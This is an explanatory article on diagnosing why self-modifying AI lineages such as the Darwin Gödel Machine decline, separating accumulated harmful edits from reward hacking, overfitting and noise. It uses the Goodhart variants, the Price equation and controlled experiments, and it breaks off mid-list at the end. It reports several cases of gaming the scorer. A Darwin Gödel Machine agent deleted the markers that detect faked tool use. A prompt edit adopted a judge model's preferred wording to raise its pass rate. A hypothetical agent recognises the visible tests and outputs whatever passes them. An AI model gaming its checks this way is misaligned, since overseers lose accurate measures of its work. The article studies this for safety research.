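# Telling objective degradation apart from reward hacking in self-modifying AI lineages

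## Self-modifying lineages and the two ways they can get worse

A self-modifying AI system is a program that changes part of itself and then keeps running in the changed form. Repeated changes produce a lineage, a chain of agents in which each one was made by editing or retraining the one before it. People build these systems hoping the changes will add up to an improvement, but they may also add up to a decline, for two different reasons. The edits may do harm that builds up over the generations, or the lineage may become good at exploiting whatever scores it, at the expense of the work the score was supposed to measure. Both can produce an agent that does its job worse than its ancestor did.

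The idea of a program that rewrites itself is decades old. One theoretical version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests, running each modified version on a benchmark. This made self-modification practical, but it also made diagnosis a problem, because a test score, unlike a proof, can mislead about whether an edit helped.

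### What changes and what stays fixed

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a modern agent into a foundation model and the scaffold around it. The foundation model is a large pretrained network, such as a language model, whose abilities are stored in its numerical weights. The scaffold consists of the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the code that controls what happens when. A lineage can change either part, but changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights.

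Many lineages edit only the scaffold and leave the model unchanged. This matters for diagnosis because an unchanged model cannot lose knowledge, so any lasting damage must be in code and text that a person can read. A lineage that retrains its weights leaves no such readable record.

### One generation, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a lineage of coding agents with a fixed model, is the standard example. Zhang and colleagues started it from one simple agent with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. They scored that agent's descendants on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and, in separate runs, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

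The DGM begins each generation by drawing a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Every agent has some chance of selection unless its score is already perfect.

The program next picks a target for improvement, usually a task that the parent failed but sometimes a standing goal from the designers, such as no longer submitting empty answers. For a failed task, a separate reasoning model reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, and the hidden tests that the attempt did not pass. It then proposes one improvement, under instructions to keep it general and not tailor it to that task. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. One such edit let the agent view files by line and replace a single string instead of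 having to rewrite the entire file.

The DGM then tests the child on the benchmark in stages. The child starts with 10 tasks and gets 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. The DGM archives any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Selection on the score therefore happens mainly in the choice of parents, and a weak agent can have strong descendants later. A lineage's viability is the share of attempted edits that yield a working agent, and it was about one half in the SWE-bench run. Over the run's 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent.

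### What the score measures

The scorer is the set of tests, reward function or judge whose output determines which agents have descendants, and the proxy score is that output as a number. True performance is how well the agent does what its designers want, which nobody can measure directly. The usual estimate is a held-out score, which comes from tests that neither the agent nor the selection step has used. The proxy gap is the proxy score minus the held-out score, with both on a common scale.

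The DGM's benchmark score is a proxy score because the search uses it to choose parents and the reasoning model that proposes the edits receives the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes hard-coded answers possible, and report that they found none when they inspected the logs and the edits. To get a held-out score, they ran the best agent from the SWE-bench lineage on Polyglot and the best agent from the Polyglot lineage on SWE-bench.

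Reward hacking has more than one definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that hardly any useful proxy meets this condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold, so that hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed, and the autonomous vehicles learn to block the highway on-ramps. This raises the average because traffic on the highway flows freely, even though the cars on the ramps stand still.

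Both definitions are based on outcomes, which is a problem for lineages. Every lineage under selection is optimized for its proxy, so one that fell below its ancestor merely because it accumulated broken code could also count as a reward hacker. To separate the two causes, a definition has to specify the mechanism. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does this by describing an agent that exploits flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in its reward function. In that narrower sense, reward hacking means raising or holding the proxy score by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of doing the task. It does not require an intention to cheat. The DGM's developers call it "objective hacking", and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a case in which an agent removed the markers used to detect faked tool use.

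Objective degradation, or accumulated damage, is a fall in true performance caused by harmful changes building up over generations, without exploitation of the scorer. ("Objective" means "real" in this term, but "goal" in the DGM's.) *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for evolving scaffolds, illustrates how edits can interfere with each other. In a run on telecom tasks, five consecutive rounds each added another "reminder" rule to the agent, and a later edit had to replace the whole set because the rules conflicted. Each reminder may have been reasonable on its own. The paper treats reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a system acquires new ones, as separate failures with separate case studies.

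A proxy gap can grow without hacking. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) followed a lineage of very small language models, each of which trained its successor on a text that the successor then had to copy. The text carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and the ancestor could answer questions on all of them. Selection acted only on how accurately and efficiently the models copied themselves. After 300 steps the lineage still copied itself well, but 26 of the fact lines had mutated and it answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. The knowledge decayed because selection did not protect it, which could happen without any model exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

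### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller, is biologists' account of how harm builds up in a small population that reproduces asexually. Most copying errors that have any effect are harmful, and members of the population come to differ in how many they carry. Eventually, by chance, no member of the group with the fewest harmful errors leaves offspring without a new one, and that group is lost. Because errors rarely reverse themselves, it doesn't come back. The next-healthiest group is then the best remaining, until it is lost in the same way.

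Baake and Gabriel explain in their review, *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, that the ratchet turns more slowly in large populations and at low mutation rates. Errors of intermediate harm bring extinction soonest, because selection lets some of them persist and their damage accumulates. Selection removes the carriers of very harmful errors almost at once, and if every error were lethal the ratchet would not turn at all.

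Mutational meltdown is the final stage of this process. As long as each generation produces more viable offspring than the environment can hold, the population gets less fit but doesn't shrink. Once a generation produces fewer, the population starts to shrink. Smaller populations lose their healthiest group sooner, so the decline accelerates until the population dies out. Hintze looked for this in software by letting tiny language models copy their own weights with random changes. Some populations melted down, while others stopped changing or adapted a little and stalled.

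Extinction alone does not prove a meltdown, though. In another of Hintze's experiments, a population drew its parents in proportion to how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant appeared whose settings were so damaged that it barely trained its model, so it used very few. It took 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17, its offspring could not replicate, and the population ended in generation 18. The badly chosen scorer caused this extinction in a couple of generations, without a long build-up of harm.

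The comparison with biology is loose in at least two ways. Mutations are blind, whereas an AI edit usually has a purpose. The DGM's editor responds to a particular failure. A successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), bases some edits on the parent's record across many tasks and others on how an agent from a different lineage handled the same task. The second kind of edit is a little like sexual recombination, which can rebuild a healthy type that the population has lost.

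*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines 145 edits in the DGM's public logs for which one can check whether the child solved the task that prompted the edit. Twelve children did, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task made no difference. This does not make the edits useless, since they are meant to be general improvements, and the test could have missed a small effect. But out of 58 tasks, a typical SWE-bench edit also repaired about seven and broke about six, which looks more like a mutation with mixed effects than the word "edit" suggests.

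Software lineages also differ from biological ones because they can keep their ancestors in an archive. The best earlier version can be restored at any time, so a lineage with a working ancestor on disk cannot go extinct in the biological sense. But restoring the best version requires knowing which one it was. If the lineage has learned to exploit the scorer, the versions that exploit it will have the highest scores in the archive.

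### A fall from 58 to 46 percent

Suppose a coding agent with a fixed model has rewritten its scaffold for 30 generations. Its developers have set aside 100 tasks that neither the agents nor the selection step has used. The generation-10 agent solves 58 percent of them, and the generation-30 agent solves 46 percent. Between those generations, the proxy score rose from 61 to 64 percent, so the proxy gap widened from 3 points to 18.

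It could be damage. Twenty generations of edits may have left conflicting instructions and half-working tools in parts of the scaffold that the visible tests rarely cover. The rise in the proxy score doesn't rule this out, as Hintze's forgotten facts show.

A lineage could be getting worse through exploitation. An edit may have made the agent recognize the visible tests and produce whatever passes them, whether or not it solves the task. Later generations would inherit the trick, and selection would favor those that had it.

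A third possibility is unintentional overfitting, where the edits are real improvements but help with little beyond the visible tests. This could easily happen in the DGM, because the 60 SWE-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to score most of their agents all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx. A lineage could become very good at working in those two code bases, and worse at others, without exploiting any flaw in the tests.

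The fall in score may also be due to chance. If two equally good agents were each tested on a separate random draw of 100 tasks, their scores would differ by 12 points or more, in either direction, about one time in ten. Giving both agents the same tasks removes part of this variation, but not the part from randomness in the model's output. And if the developers chose generation 10 for the comparison because it had the highest held-out score on the chart, some of the fall is regression to the mean.

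More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and each requires a different remedy. Stricter selection on the visible tests may limit damage, but it rewards an exploit even more. A flawed scorer needs repair, overfitting requires a wider range of tests, and noise requires only more measurements.

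## What theory predicts for each cause

In the example of the coding agent, the proxy score rose by 3 points while the held-out score fell by 12. Researchers usually read this pattern as over-optimization, which means that selection or training has pushed a system so far toward a high proxy score that its true performance suffers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the signal as a pair of inequalities. If P is the average proxy score, T the average true performance and t the number of optimization steps, it is

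P(t+1) > P(t) and T(t+1) < T(t).

A system can hack its reward without producing this signal. The exploit may have been there from the first step, or it may raise the proxy score and leave true performance unchanged. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt edit that adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

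The signal can also appear without hacking, for example when edits improve what the scorer tests but break something else. The two inequalities show that the score and the quality of the work have diverged, but not why.

### The proxy gap

In Wahi's notation, the signed proxy gap is g = P − T, with the held-out score standing in for T. The gap is positive when the scorer overrates the agent and negative when the scorer underrates it.

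The gap between visible and held-out scores depends on where the lineage started. Suppose an ancestor solves 40 percent of the visible tasks and 30 percent of the held-out ones, only because the held-out tasks are harder. Its gap is 10 points before any edits. Subtracting the ancestor's gap from the descendant's corrects for this, but not for a difference in scale between the two scores. If a later agent solves 60 percent of the visible tasks and 45 percent of the held-out ones, both scores have grown by half, but the gap has widened from 10 points to 15. Wahi therefore advises reporting both scores alongside the gap.

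A large gap between an output's score and its true quality can be harmless. A scorer that adds five points to every output's true quality still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimizing its score does no damage. Optimization causes harm when the scorer overrates the outputs that optimization will favor.

Wahi works this out exactly for a toy system with five possible outputs. In one version, the scorer gives full marks to an output that is worth only 0.10 and that the system produces 0.5 percent of the time. Taking the best-scoring of several samples at first raises true performance from about 0.31 to 0.68, because it filters out a worthless output that the system produces half the time. With more samples, the overrated output is more likely to be among them, and true performance falls toward 0.10. In another version, the scorer overrates the common worthless output, and true performance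 falls from the start. A lineage that hacks its scorer could follow either path, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about the cause.

The amount by which the agent's behavior has changed also limits how much the gap can change. Let M be the width of the range of the scorer's errors on single outputs, and let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behavior and its ancestor's, which is zero when both produce every output with the same probability. On a fixed distribution of tasks, the gap can change by at most M√(d/2). With M = 1 and d = 0.02, that is 0.10, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the measured gap has changed by more, part of the change must be measurement error. The length of an edit can't be used in place of d, because one line of instructions can change behavior a lot.

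### Predictions for each cause

The four explanations for the coding agent's decline also predict different results on other measurements. In the table below, damage has two rows because its effect on the proxy score depends on whether the scorer tests the damaged ability. "Repeat runs" are new lineages started from the same ancestor with the same scorer. An asterisk marks an inference from how the mechanism works, rather than a definition or a published result.

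| Cause | Proxy score | Held-out score | Viability | Unrelated skills | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to abilities the scorer tests | Falls once harmful edits outpace selection | Falls too* | Falls* | Fall if they rely on the damaged parts* | Decline recurs, through different edits* |
| Damage to abilities the scorer does not test | Holds or rises | Falls if the held-out tests cover those abilities* | Holds* | Decay, some sooner than others | Decline recurs, with different abilities lost* |
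| Exploitation of the scorer | Holds or rises | Stalls or falls | Holds* | Little change, unless the exploit displaces real work* | Recurs if the exploit is easy to find* |
| Overfitting to the visible tests | Rises | Rises less, stalls or falls* | Holds* | Little change or slow loss* | Gap recurs, and moves when the visible tests change* |
| Noise | The best score is too high and drops on rescoring | Varies around a constant value | Varies around a constant value* | No consistent change* | No consistent direction |

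Exploitation can be expected to make the held-out score stall or fall only if the held-out tests lack the flaw that the lineage exploits. Wahi points out that new tasks graded by the same biased judge can expose memorized answers but miss a shortcut that fools the judge on every task. Exploiting the judge would then leave no visible gap. A different judge could expose the shortcut, but it would miss overfitting if it graded the old tasks.

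Viability is an unreliable way to tell damage from exploitation. An exploit needs a working agent to carry it out, while enough damage will stop an agent from working. But a bad scorer can also destroy viability, as it did in Hintze's population, where parents were selected for low resource use, and damage may never reach the code that an agent needs to run. Falling viability is good evidence that something has broken, but it doesn't show why selection allowed it.

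### Splitting a decline with the Price equation

When developers know which agent descends from which, they can go beyond the average score. The Price equation, which George Price derived for natural selection, splits the change in a population's average into a selection term and a transmission term. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* has it in this form, as the paper applies it to inherited traits:

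change in mean z = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z)

Here z is a parent's value of some trait, z′ is the average value among its offspring, and w is its relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the average number). E is the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov, is positive when parents with more offspring tend to have offspring with higher values.

Each parent contributes to the new generation in proportion to its offspring, so the new generation's average is E(wz′), and the equation follows from this. A childless agent has no z′, which makes an equivalent form, Cov(w, z) + E(w(z′ − z)), more practical for lineages. This form weights each parent's change by w, so a childless agent adds nothing to the transmission term. The two forms always give the same total but may divide it differently, unless every edit lowers z by the same amount.

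Suppose four agents have true performance of 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48, which average 0.54. Together they produce four offspring, which replace them. In case A, the weaker agents have more offspring and each edit lowers true performance by 0.01. In case B, the stronger agents have more offspring, but each edit lowers true performance by 0.07.

| Parent's true performance | Offspring in case A | Performance of each | Offspring in case B | Performance of each |
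|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.53 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.48 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 | – |
| Average 0.54 | | Average 0.50 | | Average 0.50 |

The average falls by 0.04 in both cases. In case A, perfect copying would have produced an average of (0.56 + 0.52 + 2 × 0.48) / 4 = 0.51, so the selection term is −0.03 and the transmission term, which measures the effect of the edits, is −0.01. In case B, perfect copying would have produced an average of (2 × 0.60 + 0.56 + 0.52) / 4 = 0.57, so the selection term is +0.03 and the transmission term is −0.07.

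Case A is the pattern we would expect from exploitation once it is present in the population. Agents that cheat get high proxy scores and therefore more offspring, even though they do worse work. In case B, selection favored agents that do better work and the edits caused the harm, as expected from accumulated damage.

With so few agents, case A could also be due to luck. If chance alone had decided which parent each of the four offspring came from, the selection term would have been −0.03 or lower about 14 percent of the time. *Price's equation made clear* notes that not every covariance can be interpreted as selection, and a handful of agents in a single generation gives little basis for that interpretation.

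The split can't separate degradation from reward hacking when an edit introduces the exploit. Suppose that each edit in case B made the agent recognize the visible tests and return whatever passes them, and lowered true performance by 0.07. The arithmetic would be the same, and the exploit would appear in the transmission term, as damage does, because the equation defines transmission as everything that isn't selection, whether or not the change had a purpose.

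Researchers who apply the equation to culture face a similar problem because people often deliberately change what they pass on. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* describes individuals who modify cultural traits non-randomly, guided by their own perceptions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses laboratory scenarios that produce many of culture's non-random properties without selection. An AI editor that reads test results can likewise move a lineage in a consistent direction through transmission alone.

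Later generations may help distinguish exploitation from damage. Once some agents carry the exploit and others don't, the selection term should turn negative, as in case A. A loss that appears first in the transmission term and then in the selection term would therefore fit exploitation better than damage.

Developers could also apply the equation to both the proxy score and the held-out score. An edit that breaks a tool should lower both scores, or only the held-out score if the visible tests never use the tool. An edit that exploits the scorer should raise the proxy score while the held-out score falls or stays the same. Overfitting can produce the same pair of changes, so someone would still have to look at what the edit does.

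### When harmful edits outpace selection

The Price equation accounts for a decline after it has happened. Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski (2012), in *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection*, derive a condition for when one will occur. In their model of an asexual population, a type spreads faster the further its fitness lies above the average. Selection therefore raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, and mutation usually lowers it. Mean fitness falls when

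mutations per genome per generation × average loss per mutation > variance in fitness.

The average loss already includes the effect of beneficial mutations, so a population can decline even if it never runs out of them. Suppose the standard deviation of fitness is 0.1, so the variance is 0.01, and each agent receives one edit per generation. If 10 percent of edits add 0.05 to fitness and the other 90 percent subtract 0.02, the average loss is 0.018 − 0.005 = 0.013. This is larger than the variance, so the population declines.

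However, more mutation usually increases variance, which gives selection more to act on. Gerrish and colleagues simulated this by measuring the variance every 100 generations and resetting the mutational loss to 10 percent above it. For a long time they had to keep raising the mutation rate to sustain the decline, until the variance reached a maximum. A lineage that gets worse just after a change in how it makes edits might therefore recover without intervention.

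Fitness in this model means reproductive success, which in an AI lineage depends on the proxy score. The condition therefore applies to abilities that the scorer tests. If an ability is unrelated to the proxy score, any average loss in it will accumulate, however small, so Hintze's lineage could forget facts without a high mutation rate.

### Eigen's error threshold

Another result from biology concerns how much information a lineage can maintain. In a model by the biophysicist Manfred Eigen, one favored sequence reproduces faster than all others by a factor of 1 + s. The sequence has L units, and copying changes each unit with probability p. Baake and Gabriel give the error rate at which the population loses the favored sequence as approximately

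p = 1 − (1 / (1 + s))^(1/L).

Solving for length gives a maximum of L = ln(1 + s) / −ln(1 − p). If the favored sequence reproduces twice as fast as the others (s = 1) and the error rate is 0.001 per unit (p = 0.001), the maximum length is 0.6931 / 0.0010005, or about 693 units. At that length only half of the copies are free of errors, which cancels the doubled reproduction. The simpler approximation p = s/L would give 1,000 units, but it is accurate only when s is small. Raising the error rate to 0.01 cuts the maximum to about 69 units.

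The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every sequence other than the favored one is equally bad.
- Errors strike each unit independently and at the same rate.
- The population is infinite.
- No error ever restores the favored sequence.

The assumption of a single sharp fitness peak matters most. If each additional error instead reduces fitness by the same factor, there is no error threshold, and Baake and Gabriel explain that fitness and genetic structure fade gradually as the error rate rises. In one model with many fitness peaks, a rising error rate first moves the population from the highest peak to lower but more numerous ones, and only later destroys its structure. They consider it dubious at best to apply the single-peak model to whole genomes.

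In some software, though, nearly every copying error is fatal. Hintze's simplest self-replicating language model reproduced from a genome of 1,791 bytes, almost all of it code. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring genomes were exact copies, and none of the other 17 produced a working model. At that rate, a parent needs about 1.4 offspring on average to replace itself. The assumption that errors are independent fits less well. In one offspring, four neighboring bytes of a file name changed at once, and the trained model was saved where the program running the experiment did not look for it.

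An ordinary coding agent fits the model less well. Many edits to its instructions do no harm, and an editor changes a few related lines on purpose rather than altering each line with a fixed probability. The figure of 693 units therefore can't be used to estimate how long an agent's code can safely become. Nobody knows the shape of the agent's fitness landscape, so both a sudden collapse and a slow decline would be consistent with damage.

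A lineage can also avoid the threshold by keeping exact copies, as an archive does. Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its mutation rate to zero, though it then stops evolving.

### The winner's curse

Noise can make performance appear to decline even when no edit has done harm. Suppose 20 agents have the same true performance and each receives one score, with normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The highest of the 20 scores lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score therefore overstates its true performance by an average of 1.87 × 3.3 = 6.2 points, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

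If the developers score the winner again, the new score has a fresh error that averages zero, so they should expect a fall of about 6 points. The score will fall 20 times in 21 on average, because the new score and the original 20 are draws from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest.

The 3.3-point figure is the spread of the differences between parents' and children's scores in one run, taken from He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. Each difference includes the errors of two scores, so if the edits in that run had no real effect, the error of a single score would be about 3.3 / √2 = 2.3 points. The best of 20 agents would then appear about 4 points better than it is, instead of 6.

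The excess in the best score grows slowly with the number of agents. At 3.3 points of noise, the best of 100 equally good agents looks about 8 points better than it is. A longer run therefore tends to produce a more misleading record score, even if nothing else changes.

The winner's curse can also look like damage in the Price equation. If selection picks a parent for its high score, that score is probably inflated, while its child's score is not. Comparing the two makes the edit look harmful and adds a false loss to the transmission term. Scoring the parent again and using only the new score in the comparison removes this bias.

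When agents differ in true performance, some of the winner's lead is real. If true performance also had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the best-scoring of 20 agents would score about 8.7 points above the average. About half of that lead would be real, and the other half would disappear on rescoring.

Rescoring an unedited agent is an easy way to check for noise, since neither damage nor exploitation should make an agent worse while its code stays the same. It cannot rule out overfitting, because an agent that happens to suit the visible tasks will still suit them the second time.

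### Where Goodhart's law separates the causes

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The winner's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. The random choice of visible tasks also adds error, so this form covers mild overfitting as well as noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian statistics can lower high scores by the expected error. In this simple model, higher-scoring agents are still better on average. Regressional Goodhart therefore makes improvements look larger than they are, but does not by itself explain why a lineage would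 fall below its ancestor.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. In a lineage, tests that catch the mistakes of early agents may miss the different mistakes of later ones. The gap between the score and actual performance can then open abruptly even if no edit targets the scorer, so it is easy to mistake for hacking from the scores alone.

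In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy but doesn't affect the goal as their earlier correlation suggested it would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against learned scorers, gives the example of answer length. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers are long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. The paper predicts that this will look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. If so, it would be hard to tell from score curves alone whether a lineage is padding its answers or has been lucky with noise. Rescoring should help, because padding raises the score every time.

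Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers for faked tool use resembles this case, because it changed the measurement without improving the behavior being measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies and warns that its scaling laws might break down for models that are. Its curves are therefore a poor guide to deliberate exploitation by a current agent.

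The online essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. Its author is less sure of this objection than of the others, but it matters for diagnosis because no pattern in the scores can establish what an agent was aiming at. Reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the scorer, can be causal or adversarial, and one can identify it without determining which.

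The harm from over-optimization depends on the scorer's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, where very large errors are not vanishingly rare, favor harm. A test program has this sort of error if it occasionally gives full marks to an agent that has done nothing, and a lineage that searches long enough may find it. A held-out score that levels off while the proxy score keeps rising fits the weak form. The coding agent's fall from 58 to 46 percent would require the strong form or some other cause.

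Accumulated damage falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart effect, in which optimization breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Harmful edits can build up even when parents are chosen at random, and the proxy score may track the decline accurately throughout. Damage should therefore grow with the number of edits, while Goodhart effects should grow with the strength of selection on the proxy.

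## Controlled experiments in which the damage is known

When researchers set the rate of harmful changes or plant a fault, they know the cause of a decline before they measure it, so they can check whether the damage produces the signs that theory predicts. Researchers have run such experiments on tiny language models, the written instructions of a small agent, and libraries of saved procedures.

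### Weights as a genome

In one of Hintze's experiments, a language model's genome is its weights. The model has only 10,761 weights and has learned to write out a single program of 2,030 bytes. To make a child, the experiment's software prompts the model for this program and runs it. The program loads a copy of the parent's weights, changes a few at random, and saves the result. The child must then write out the program using its changed weights. If its version doesn't run, or doesn't save a model, the child is not viable.

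The program also contains a controller for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A viable model whose controller handles c of the 80 test trials correctly has a fitness of 1.2^c, so each extra success raises its expected number of children by 20 percent. Models that are not viable have a fitness of zero. The software fills the 100 places in each generation by drawing parents in proportion to fitness, and it keeps no archive.

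Hintze ran 100 populations from each of four ancestors for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestors differed only in the chance that any one weight would change, which ranged from 3 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The average child received about 1.1 changed weights at the highest rate, while only about one child in 30 received any change at the lowest.

Viability fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate most populations died out, which Hintze identifies as mutational meltdown. About 70 percent of the program is code for copying, so most mutations that altered the program damaged the copying rather than the game, and selection could not remove them fast enough.

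The game scores of viable models gave little sign that some populations were losing the ability to reproduce. At every mutation rate, these models improved on the ancestor's 50 percent, reaching 57 to 60 percent on average before they stalled. Developers who keep only working agents, as the DGM does, could miss a meltdown in the same way unless they also count the failed edits.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction because they stopped mutating their weights. In nearly all of their viable members, the line of code that mutates the weights had acquired the characters "#0". Python ignores the rest of a line after "#", so the program now copied the weights exactly. Each population evolved this change independently. A model that makes perfect copies has an advantage because none of its children inherits a new lethal mutation.

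Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, but forcing lineages to keep changing didn't make them adapt. All 80 populations run under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

A frozen lineage has a flat score and steady viability, so on those two measurements it looks like a healthy lineage that has run out of improvements. Comparing each child with its parent would tell the two apart. Edits that change nothing also occur in ordinary agents. In a later experiment by He with a tool-using agent, 186 of 357 working rewrites reproduced the agent exactly.

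### A collapse that recovered and one that did not

Low viability does not always lead to extinction. Hintze also ran populations in which the genome was a text, and each parent trained its child from scratch to reproduce that text. The ancestor was a deliberately poor copier, and only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Each member of the population had a fixed amount of computation, used first for its own training and then for offspring, so training with less computation and copying accurately were both advantageous.

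In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 members were viable, and the population appeared to be in meltdown. But by generation 16, viable members were making exact copies 92 percent of the time. The recovery came from two mutations that spread through the whole population, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

Hintze chose parents in one population by how few resources they needed to replicate, and that population died out in generation 18. It had the same ancestor and size as the other population, and differed mainly in the rule for choosing parents. The pair is a rare comparison between a sound scorer and a flawed one, although Hintze reports only one population under each rule.

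In both populations, a mutant or its descendants took over. A rapid takeover does not prove exploitation, since a real improvement spreads in the same way. The two cases differed in whether the successful mutant's offspring worked. In the surviving population, the mutants that spread left more viable offspring, while the mutant that won under the flawed rule left no viable offspring.

### What selection did not protect

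Hintze followed three lineages, including the one that forgot 16 of its 100 facts, to see what happens to content that selection ignores. Each lineage had a single model at each step, and that model's best child always replaced it, even when the child was worse, so no earlier version was kept.

Another of these lineages carried an abridged short story that its models copied but never used. Selection acted on the accuracy of copying and the resources it used. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and its meaning, as measured by a separate language model, had moved steadily away from the original. Hintze describes this as drift, but two deletions accounted for most of the shortening, and selection may have favored them because a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy.

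The same lineage cut the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates one piece of text to another. A model that reproduces one fixed text can do without it. Whether the loss counts as damage depends on what the designer wanted. It was an improvement for Hintze, who wanted a replicator, but a designer who wanted a general language model would conclude that the lineage had destroyed one while its score rose.

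The clearest case is the third lineage, which Hintze selected only for its score on the block-catching game. Its controller's score rose from 0.475 to perfect by step 107. By then, the lineage also had two faults that the score could not detect. A mutation at step 2 had broken the rule for when training should stop, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy in two of the three models Hintze checked. At step 97, another mutation damaged the part of the program that generates new controllers. It could no longer write three of the 12 letters used to encode controllers, which limited the lineage's ability to change further.

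These results support the prediction that untested abilities can decay while the proxy score holds or rises. Because there was only one lineage of each kind, they don't show how often this happens or how fast.

### Revising good instructions and faulty ones

A controlled study by He tested whether making edits for a reason, rather than at random as Hintze did, avoids such damage. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, following a short set of written instructions. It answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories, such as arithmetic, counting and navigation. The same model then rewrote the instructions.

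The experiment started from two versions of the agent's instructions. The clean version told the agent to reason briefly, finish with a line beginning "Answer:", and give option letters for multiple-choice questions. With these instructions, it answered 79.4 percent of the questions correctly. The other version added three bad rules: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and use particular phrases for navigation answers. The agent ignored the navigation rule, but the other two cut its score to 53.3 percent. By He's criterion, the planted rules caused 51 of the 84 failures under this version.

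For most revisions, the editor saw one failed question chosen at random, the agent's response, and the correct answer. For a few others, it learned only which category was weak or received no evidence. Every revision started from one of the two original versions, so the changes below each result from a single edit.

| Original instructions | What the editor saw | Working revisions | Mean change in score (points) | Revisions that beat the original |
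|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One failed question | 27 | −19.0 | 4 |
| Clean | Name of a weak category | 6 | −38.4 | 0 |
| Clean | Nothing | 3 | −35.4 | 0 |
| With planted rules | One failed question | 28 | +5.4 | 21 |
| With planted rules | Name of a weak category | 6 | −1.2 | 3 |
| With planted rules | Nothing | 4 | −12.4 | 1 |

The edits to the clean instructions helped on some questions. The revised agent correctly answered about half of the failed questions that the editor had seen, compared with 27 percent of the original agent's other failures. But while the average revision repaired about 10 questions, it broke about 44 that the original agent had answered correctly. With the planted rules, the average revision repaired about 21 and broke about 11.

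The 5.4-point gain was measured on a set of 180 questions that included the editor's example, but that one question can account for at most 0.6 points of it. In a second study, on questions no editor had seen, revising instructions that contained a planted rounding rule still raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

### How much of the loss was real

He classified all 1,201 cases in which a revision of the clean instructions, made after seeing a failed question, broke a correct answer:

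- In 42 percent, the agent gave a different answer.
- In 30 percent, it reached the limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) before answering.
- In 16 percent, it gave an answer in a format that the scoring program did not accept.
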